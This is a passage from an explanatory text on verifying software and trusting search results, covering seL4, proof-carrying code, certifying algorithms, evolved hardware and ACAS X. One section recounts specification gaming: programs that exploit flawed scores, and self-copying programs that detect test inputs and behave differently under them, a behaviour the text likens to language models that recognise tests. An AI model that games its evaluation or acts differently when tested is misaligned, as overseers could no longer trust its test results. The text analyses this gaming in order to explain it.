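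Most of the difficulty came from the kernel's more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated. One was that every backward pointer in the scheduler's linked lists leads to the right item. A stray write anywhere in the kernel could break this, so the team had to check every function, not just those that handle the lists. In Suh's terms, the kernel is heavily coupled. The designers tried to keep the invariants simple.

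Concurrency makes this worse, because an activity that stops halfway has to leave the data in a state that every other activity can use. The verified kernel therefore runs on one processor core and handles most requests without a break. It also keeps interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) switched off most of the time. During a long operation, such as deleting an object, the kernel checks at a few points whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it saves its progress, leaves the operation, handles the interrupt, and then restarts the operation, repeating all its initial checks.

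Authorised applications outside the kernel mostly decide how to allocate memory. The kernel only checks that a new object lies wholly within a free region and overlaps nothing else. The proof therefore doesn't have to show that the applications' allocation policies are sensible.

Reusing memory is more delicate, because something may still refer to what was there before. Searching the whole system for such references would be slow, so seL4 uses a test that looks at a single pointer. Access to any object requires a capability, an unforgeable token held by the kernel on a program's behalf, and the kernel records which capabilities derive from which. The argument for the test runs roughly as follows:

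- Every object in use has a capability somewhere.
- A capability for an object inside a region always descends from the capability for that region.
- If the region's capability has no descendants, nothing in the region is in use, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

The team proved the first two statements as invariants. Without them, the one-pointer test would be a risky shortcut, so this part of the code depends on the argument for its correctness.

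These choices reduce ordinary speed only slightly. A common measure of microkernel speed is the number of processor cycles needed to pass a message between programs. In the 2014 figures, the verified version of seL4 took 227 cycles, the best unverified version took 188, and a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206. The seL4 team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each round of tuning requires more proof work.

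The effect on response time was larger. The first analysis of seL4's timing gave a worst case of around one second, although the correctness proof had already established that every request finishes. After redesigning parts of the kernel, the team calculated that an interrupt might wait up to 481 microseconds. The longest wait they measured was 95 microseconds. They estimated that they could reduce the calculated limit to about 60 microseconds if the kernel didn't have to be proved correct, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial system. A wait of half a millisecond is acceptable for many real-time systems but not for all.

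### Effort and bugs

The last gap in the correctness proof closed on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The proof then ran to about 200,000 lines, including libraries, for 8,700 lines of C. The 2014 paper breaks down the work, including later additions:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
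| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |

The two refinement proofs thus took five times as long as the kernel itself, even without the tools. At 220 working days a year, that is fewer than four lines of C per person per day. The team expected that a second kernel of this kind would need only about six person-years of proof. They also calculated that kernel and correctness proof together had cost $362 per line, compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 for software certified to a high security level by conventional means. (The 2009 paper gave that rule as $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo.)

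Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a second type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed another 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because nobody had tested the code as thoroughly as a safety-critical product would require. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or updates that a programmer had missed, and more testing would probably have found many of them. But many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware reported "no interrupt" with one value and the code checked for a different one.

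None of the 144 bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement proof had already eliminated those. seL4 followed Dijkstra's advice only in part. The design and its proof developed together, but the programmers wrote the C code in about two months, and it was proved correct afterwards.

Later changes can also take a lot of effort. Adding a request that combines several existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of capability changed under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) says that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would need over a thousand person-years.

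Railway engineers had already used refinement on a larger program. The driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, depend on safety software written with the B method, created by Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers begin with an abstract model and its invariants, then add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version respects the old one, until a translator can turn the model into ordinary code. Abrial's 2006 survey of formal methods in industry lists about 115,000 lines of B models, 86,000 lines of the resulting Ada code and 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved about 92% of these statements automatically, and people spent roughly seven person-months on the rest, not counting the work of writing the models. This effort isn't directly comparable with seL4's, partly because the seL4 team wrote their C by hand to keep the kernel fast, and so had to prove things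 about pointers and packed data that a translator could have avoided.

AI systems now write proofs themselves, which is changing how much work a proof takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### The proofs since 2009

The team and its successors have extended the guarantee towards what users want. They have proved that, under the specification and in suitable configurations, one program cannot alter another's data or obtain its confidential information without authorisation. Heiser puts the total length of the proofs at well over a million lines.

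Each type of processor needs its own proofs. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors. In June it had finished the correctness proof of a major new version of seL4 for RISC-V processors. That version limits how much processor time each program can use, so a critical task such as a control loop can share a processor with less important software and still meet its deadlines.

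The proofs still cover seL4 only when it runs on a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs about a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel for completion in the third quarter of 2028. Manufacturers already use seL4 without these proofs. Heiser reports that it has protected autonomous aircraft for years and has been in the electric cars of the Chinese company NIO since 2024.

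### What the theorem assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorem holds. The processor must work as the model describes. About 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly code must be correct, and so must the handling of caches, the small fast memories next to the processor. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof checker must also be correct, but the Foundation considers an error there very unlikely, partly because a small independent program can recheck the proofs.

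The proof also assumes that about 1,200 lines of start-up code establish the kernel's invariants. It shows only that the kernel preserves them once it is running. In the summing loop, the first step of the proof was to show that the invariant held at the outset.

A fault reported in July 2026 shows that these conditions matter in practice. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough authority on some 32-bit Arm systems could crash the whole machine by making the kernel perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer accessible. The fault was in all earlier versions and affected verified configurations. It did not contradict the theorem, which assumed that cache maintenance was correct. A later release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, to which Anthropic contributed fault reports.

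The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. Littlewood and Strigini wanted this sort of evidence about how often "proved" properties fail, but this evidence covers a single system and comes from the organisation that maintains it.

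The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, for instance because another program has left traces in a shared cache. Sison (2026) cites tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instructions for clearing many of these traces, so software could not close some timing channels.

The theorem also does not establish that the specification is a good one. The abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, so it is easier to examine, but people still have to judge whether it describes what they need. Proving that it has particular properties, such as confidentiality, helps only with the properties somebody thought to state.

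An application can be dangerous even on a kernel that meets its specification. In a car, seL4 could prevent a faulty entertainment program from changing the brake controller's memory, unless the car's designers had given the program permission to do so. But if the brake controller itself calculated too little force, the kernel would run that calculation as written. The car's safety case would therefore need separate evidence about the brake controller and about how the parts work together. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves as proved.

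## Proof-carrying code: checking a result without trusting its maker

The team that proved seL4 correct also designed it, but the user of a program often knows nothing about its author. Operating systems of the 1990s, for example, let applications install small programs inside the kernel, where an unsafe one could corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies such a program should also supply a proof that it is safe, a combination they called proof-carrying code. The receiving computer checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed.

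### How the scheme works

The designers of the receiving system, or host, begin by publishing a safety policy, which has three parts:

- A precondition states what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory the program may read.
- A fixed procedure turns any program into a verification condition, a logical statement which, if true, means that the program never breaks the safety rules.
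- A list of logical and arithmetical rules states which steps a proof may use.

The producer writes the program, computes its verification condition and finds a proof of it by any available means. The host receives the machine code with the proof, computes the verification condition again from that code, and checks that the proof establishes it. The host runs the program only if the proof passes, and can then run it any number of times without further checks.

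Because the host recomputes the condition, its users need not trust the producer. If somebody alters the code in transit, the condition will normally change and the proof will no longer match it. An altered program can pass only if it still has a valid proof, and is therefore still safe. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it shows who sent a program, not whether it is safe.

### Packet filters

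Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that check each incoming network packet to determine whether an application should receive it. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers unchanged and jump only forwards, so that it always finished.

A simplified filter that accepts all packets of the internet protocol (IP) might run as follows, where register r1 holds the address at which the packet starts and r2 holds its length in bytes:

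    r4 := the 8 bytes at address r1 + 8
    r4 := the part of r4 that gives the packet's type
    r0 := 1 if r4 is the code for IP, otherwise 0
    return

The host computes the verification condition by working backwards from the last instruction. The return adds no requirement, because the policy doesn't restrict the filter's answer. The two lines of arithmetic add none either. The first line reads memory, so it requires the address r1 + 8 to be readable. The verification condition is therefore that, whatever the registers and memory contain, if the precondition holds, then r1 + 8 is readable.

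According to the precondition, every packet has at least 64 bytes, and r1 + i is readable whenever i is a multiple of 8, at least 0 and less than r2. The proof is short:

- 8 is a multiple of 8 and is at least 0.
- 8 is less than 64, and r2 is at least 64, so 8 is less than r2.
- Therefore r1 + 8 is readable.

If the filter read from r1 + 64 instead, the proof would fail, because a packet might have exactly 64 bytes.

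Some filters must calculate where to read. The port number that identifies the receiving application can start anywhere from 16 to 76 bytes into a packet, depending on a length stored in the packet. A safe filter must therefore compare the position with r2 before reading. At a branch, the verification condition contains one requirement for each outcome, so the proof for the branch that reads memory can assume the comparison succeeded.

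Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175 MHz processor:

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

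The usual method at the time was the BSD Packet Filter, in which the kernel interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. These filters were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying ones. Software fault isolation inserts instructions that keep memory accesses within a permitted region. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds bounds checks. The compiler could not remove many of these checks, mainly because the language had no way to express that every packet has at least 64 bytes.

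Checking the proof takes time, but only once. For the TCP filter, the faster code recovered that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted filter, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network that supplied the test data carried about 1,000 packets per second, so recovering the time would take about one second in the first case and half a minute in the second.

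### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

Finding a proof means choosing which rules to apply and in what order, and no algorithm can do this for every program. To check a proof, a computer only has to confirm that each step follows one of the rules. Necula and Lee's checker needed about five pages of C. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than checking. It sometimes got stuck until someone supplied a fact as simple as "if r1 is greater than 0, it is at least 0".

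Loops widen the gap between finding a proof and checking it, because someone has to think of an invariant, but confirming one takes only a few routine steps, as with the summing loop earlier. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The host could then check the proof in 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version.

Checking can take a long time, since a proof can be exponentially longer than its program. This tends to happen with long runs of conditional branches. Necula and Lee, who wrote their programs by hand, suggested that they had avoided the problem because people find programs with this structure hard to understand. A program found by search might well have it. The producer can shorten the proof by stating invariants at intermediate points, which divide it into smaller pieces, or simplify it by adding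 run-time checks, which slow the program.

### Shrinking the trusted base

With proof-carrying code, the host's users do not have to trust the code's producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. They must still trust the processor, the safety policy, the program that computes verification conditions and the proof checker.

The program that computes verification conditions can be large. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports one with 23,000 lines of C. A bug in this program could make the host check a valid proof of the wrong statement. Many systems also had built-in rules about data types, which their designers had proved only on paper.

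Appel's version does without both. The policy describes in logic what each machine instruction does. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers in a third and leaves everything else unchanged. The description omits forbidden actions, so a program that is about to read forbidden memory has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove this from the axioms of logic and arithmetic, and must also prove any rules about data types that the argument uses. The proofs become harder, but the producer does the extra work, and a mistake in a proof leads only to rejection.

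In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues reduced the trusted code to under 2,700 lines. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had 36,000, and conventional Java systems had 50,000 to 200,000. Research on early web browsers that ran Java had found about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about twelve such bugs and 2,700 about one. This comparison is crude because the programs are very different.

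Of those lines, 1,865 were the specification, mostly a description of the Sparc processor. As with seL4, people still have to judge whether the specification is right. Generating the proofs also took much more work than checking them. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the paper that combined all the parts of the project appeared in 2010.

### Certifying algorithms

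A similar method works for checking single answers. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate that a simple program can use to check that the answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether one can colour every point red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

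Suppose a program must decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins two different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also gives the colouring, and anyone can check that each line joins a red point to a green one. If it answers no, it gives an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate around a loop, so a loop of five points would run red, green, red, green, red, and the line that closes the loop would join two red points.

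The program finds its certificate as follows:

1. It colours one point red, that point's neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. It records which point gave each one its colour.
2. It then looks for a line that joins two points of the same colour. If there is none, it returns the colouring.
3. If there is one, it follows the records back from both ends until the two routes meet. Because the ends have the same colour, the routes have either both an even number of lines or both an odd number. Their total is even, and the line between the ends makes it odd.

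To check the answer, the user needs to understand only why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, matters only to the programmer.

McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certifying algorithms, which give evidence for their answers, to a bug in a software library called LEDA. One of its programs tested whether a graph could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent two of LEDA's developers a graph that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing. The code implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly, and finding the mistake took days. The developers then made the program give evidence for both yes and no answers. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, though for many problems nobody had found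 one.

### Search inside a compiler

Compilers face a harder colouring problem. A program may use any number of variables, but a processor has a limited number of registers, and two variables in use at the same time normally cannot share one. If each variable is a point and a line joins each pair that cannot share, assigning registers means colouring the graph with one colour per register. With more than two colours, nobody knows a method that is always fast, so compilers search with rules of thumb. Checking a finished colouring still means looking at each line once.

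CompCert, a C compiler for critical embedded systems, has machine-checked proofs that compilation preserves a program's behaviour. Its developers wrote the colouring algorithm in ordinary, unproved code, but proved correct the program that checks each colouring.

*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extended the check to all of register allocation, including moving some variables to slower memory. The checker works backwards through the code, recording which register must hold which variable. Suppose an instruction needs the variable y from register 3. If the checker then reaches an earlier instruction that puts a new value of a different variable into register 3, it rejects the result because y might not be there when needed.

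The checker has 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof, whereas fully proving CompCert's original allocator correct took more than 10,000 lines. Checking added 6% to compilation time and found several mistakes in an allocator that Rideau and Leroy had written. The checker raised no false alarms on their test programs. Rideau and Leroy did not prove that it accepts every correct result, so a user might occasionally get an error message instead of a compiled program.

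Translation validation checks a single run of a compiler, and its result doesn't apply to later runs. The tool that compares seL4's binary with its C code works the same way.

### Solvers that log their proofs

eBPF, the modern successor to packet filters in Linux, lets users load small programs into the kernel. The kernel analyses each program before running it, but the analysis is coarse and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes u bytes, the second starts at byte u and takes at most 800 − u, so it ends by byte 800. The kernel tracks the start and the length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

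Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed passing such cases to a solver outside the kernel. The kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the limit. If the formula contradicts itself, the program is safe there. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code and may search at length for a contradiction, but they can log the steps that lead to it. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel then reads the log once. For the buffer, the log has 33 steps, including one that cancels u against −u. Sun reports that with this method the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes and took less than about three seconds to check.

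Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while writing a formal description of how it works. It accepted some steps without checking them and used some invalid rules of arithmetic. The researchers could forge certificates that made the kernel accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement that runs 1.3 times as fast and has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. Users must still trust the C compiler, the part of the kernel that writes the formula, and the definitions the proof relies on.

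### When a certificate is enough

None of these checks depends on how anyone found the answer. People can therefore trust the result of a blind search if a sound checker accepts its certificate and the desired property is stated precisely. Some researchers now want to require such proofs for AI systems' outputs.

A certificate can cover a whole program or only one answer. Necula and Lee's proofs cover every packet a filter might receive. For the sorting networks described earlier, a simple check can show that one output is in order and contains the right numbers, but the network may still fail on the next list. If a compiler's output fails its check, the programmer can try again, but a collision-avoidance system that rejected its own advice with 25 seconds left would need a fallback to give the pilot.

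The properties proved in these examples are also narrow. The filter proofs mainly concern memory access, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass the check. *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula's paper from the following year, extended the method to type safety, which prevents a program from, say, treating a number as an address. CompCert's guarantee is much broader because the source program specifies what the compiled program should do, but few systems have such a convenient specification.

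The safety policy can be hard to write even for small kernel programs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that would check certificates for whole eBPF programs, and identifies the policy as a central design problem. The policy has to cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program can call, and change as the kernel does.

A certificate also need not explain how a program works. To find the port number, Necula and Lee's TCP filter takes eight bytes of the packet as one number, shifts it right by 46 bits, keeps four bits and adds 16. The shift of 46 combines a right shift of 48, which reaches the stored header length, with a left shift of two, which multiplies that length by four. A proof that the filter reads only permitted memory can be complete without mentioning this. To adapt the filter to another protocol, an engineer would have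 to work out why the shift is 46 and then find a new proof.

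## An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna: results of search with no explanation

Necula and Lee's packet filters came with proofs, so it did not matter how they were found. Most products of search come with only a record of tests. How far we can rely on that record depends on what the tests covered and whether the search itself used those tests. A circuit that never left the laboratory and an antenna that flew on three NASA satellites illustrate this. Both were designed by evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat.

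### Thompson's tone detector

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass them along, and 1,800 bits set the behaviour of the whole corner.

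This task would be easy with a clock. A clock that ticks ten million times a second ticks about 5,000 times while a 1 kHz square wave is high, but only 500 times while a 10 kHz wave is high, so a designer could tell them apart by counting the ticks and comparing the total with 1,500. Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Many people thought this made the task impossible, because each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

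The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order. During each burst, a separate circuit added up the output voltage over time. The score was

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |.

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that circuits that only copied their input to their output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score, and the search could get stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

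The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 strings were offspring of the current generation, and higher-ranked parents had more offspring on average. The computer often combined two parents, and it made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope except for occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

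### What the circuit depended on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without making the circuit perform worse, and found that it needed only 32 cells.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding the output of one of them constant severely damaged performance, although no other cell took that output as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a normal circuit diagram.

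Later analysis explained more of the circuit's behaviour, but not all of it. Soon after the input goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state in which researchers could detect no activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input falls, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that has just ended, so something must have stored that length. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* mentions parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's parts, as a possible explanation. The unconnected cells lie along signal paths where small delays matter, which would explain their influence.

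This partial explanation was still useful because it supported a conclusion that tests with half-second bursts could not have established. The circuit returns to the same fixed state whenever its input is high, so it is unlikely to start behaving erratically after a long period of normal service.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During evolution, the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes rose to 5 volts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) overstates the circuit's fragility by saying that it worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

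When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

A more recent experiment found a stronger dependence on the chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, on a modern FPGA. The evolved circuit produced no measurable output on two other chips of the same model, and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz on all four chips they tried.

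Conventional designers avoid this dependence by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can affect each other. A clock is one such restriction. If the manufacturer guarantees that every cell settles within five billionths of a second, a signal can pass through up to 20 cells between ticks of a clock that ticks ten million times a second. The exact delays then make no difference, so the argument applies to untested chips too. The tone counter would also tolerate a bad clock. At half speed, it would count 2,500 and 250 ticks, which are still on either side of 1,500.

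### The Space Technology 5 antenna

The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for X-band radio, a range of microwave frequencies. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) say in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that the main difficulty was combining a wide beam of circularly polarised waves with a wide range of frequencies.

The antenna search used two evolutionary algorithms. One described an antenna as unbranched arms of bent wire. The other used a tree of instructions, such as extending the wire by some length or turning it by some angle, and allowed the wire to branch. A simulator calculated how each candidate would behave, and the score depended on how strong the signal was in the required directions and how much power the antenna reflected back towards the transmitter.

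The researchers built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm, and the two performed very similarly. The mission's antenna contractor designed an antenna by conventional methods. According to an earlier account by Lohn, Hornby and colleagues, this was a quadrifilar helix, which has four spiral wires. Lohn and colleagues report that the evolved antennas performed comparably to it.

NASA changed the mission's requirements while the evolved antennas were going through flight-qualification tests. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the researchers changed little besides the scoring and ran the search again. Within a month, they had designed, built and tested two new antennas. NASA approved one of them and flew three copies on its satellites from 22 March to 30 June 2006.

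Nobody had to explain the wire's shape because the requirements concerned only the antenna's external behavior. Engineers could list the frequencies and directions it had to serve and measure a finished antenna across all of them. The signal changes gradually with direction, so closely spaced measurements also provide evidence about the directions between them. A bent wire's response also does not depend on earlier signals. These general properties of antennas made the measurements strong evidence about this one.

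Nobody had specified the range of temperatures, supply voltages, chips and neighbouring equipment over which Thompson's circuit had to work, because he was doing basic research and had no customer. Without that range, even a perfect score could not show that the circuit was fit for use anywhere else.

How each search tested its candidates also mattered. The antenna candidates existed only in a simulator, so the search could not adapt a design to the quirks of one piece of metal. It could have adapted a design to errors in the simulator, but measurements of the built antennas would probably have revealed those errors. The tone detector search scored its candidates on the same chip on which the detector had to work, so it could exploit that chip's quirks from the start.

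### Passing the test that guided the search

A test also provides weaker evidence if the search has already used it to choose the winner. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 random test cases. If an engineer writes a single program and it passes, a failure rate as high as 5% is hard to believe.

Now suppose that a search generates 1,000 programs, each of which fails on 5% of inputs, and runs the same test on each. If their failures are independent, about six will pass by luck, and there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will. The search then returns a program with a perfect score. That score is almost no evidence that the program is reliable, because a search through 1,000 bad candidates would nearly always produce one.

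Adding a single faultless program to the 1,000 does not help much. About six bad programs pass the test with it, so someone who picks at random from those that passed has about a one in seven chance of getting it. If the chosen program then passes a second test of 100 new cases, which each bad program again has a 0.6% chance of passing, the probability that it is faultless rises to about 97%.

The second test has this effect only if the search did not use it. If the engineers reject every program that fails and keep generating more until one passes both tests, the two tests of 100 cases become one selection test of 200. If each program fails on 5% of inputs, they would need about 28,500 candidates on average to find one that passes by luck. That is a large number for an engineer writing programs by hand, but only about a ninth of the number of trials in Thompson's experiment.

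The example treats candidates as independent draws, but evolution and network training build each round on the last, so features that raise the score can accumulate even if they are useless outside the test. The tone detector's main weakness was that it evolved on a chip and in a room that hardly changed. Luck on particular cases probably mattered less, because the detector had to keep performing well over many generations with the tones in a new order each time.

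### Flaws in the score

A high score can also mislead because the scoring is wrong. Lehman and colleagues collected such cases from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. One involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each version passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

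In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs were applying forces that would have been disastrous on a real carrier. These forces were too large for the simulator to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

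Bird and Layzell describe a similar problem with a physical circuit. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Oscillation rarely arises by chance in such circuits, so to get the search started he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and these signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

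### What fresh tests and varied conditions recover

Someone who wants to use an evolved system can reply that these problems have remedies. Engineers can hold back some test cases until the search is over, and they can vary conditions during both the search and the final test. Each remedy works for a different part of the problem.

Held-out tests remove the effect of luck in the selection, so engineers can use them to estimate how often the system fails on inputs from the same source, under the same conditions and by the same standard. The usual limits on what testing alone can support still apply. New lists would not have exposed the program that returned an empty list if the tests had still checked only whether the output was sorted, and new landings in the same simulator could have repeated the overflow. To find these faults, somebody had to look at what the programs did or judge them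 by a different standard.

Testing an evolved circuit under varied conditions extends the evidence to those conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped this would make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one, but said success was uncertain because no experiment could include every combination. Whitley and colleagues report that he later built equipment to do this, which he called the Evolvatron.

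Testing an evolved circuit still requires somebody to think of the conditions to test. Bird and Layzell report that some circuits stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. A list of test conditions written in advance would probably not have included the soldering iron.

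Adding a check can also change what the search produces. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. A similar problem arises with language models that recognise tests. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in normal running, but programs still got through by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying. He solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds during the run and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

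## ACAS X: collision avoidance by an optimised table and by neural networks

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the intended successor to TCAS II, also comes from a search, but this search produces part of a safety argument along with the design. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method for the FAA. Engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory. A computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation in the description.

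*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) gave two reasons for the change: TCAS II contained heuristic rules whose justification had been lost, and a recent repair to one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected other parts.

### Working backwards from the collision

The engineers treat collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In ACAS X, a state includes the difference in altitude between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time left before they could collide, and the current advisory. A near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally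 and 100 feet vertically, has a very high cost. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and reversing or strengthening one adds to it.

Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state by starting at the moment of the possible collision and working backwards. The expected cost of action a in state s, with t steps left, is

cost(s, a, t) = immediate cost of a + average over next states s′ of the lowest cost available in s′ with t − 1 steps left.

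The computer records the action with the lowest cost and uses that cost when it calculates the states one step earlier.

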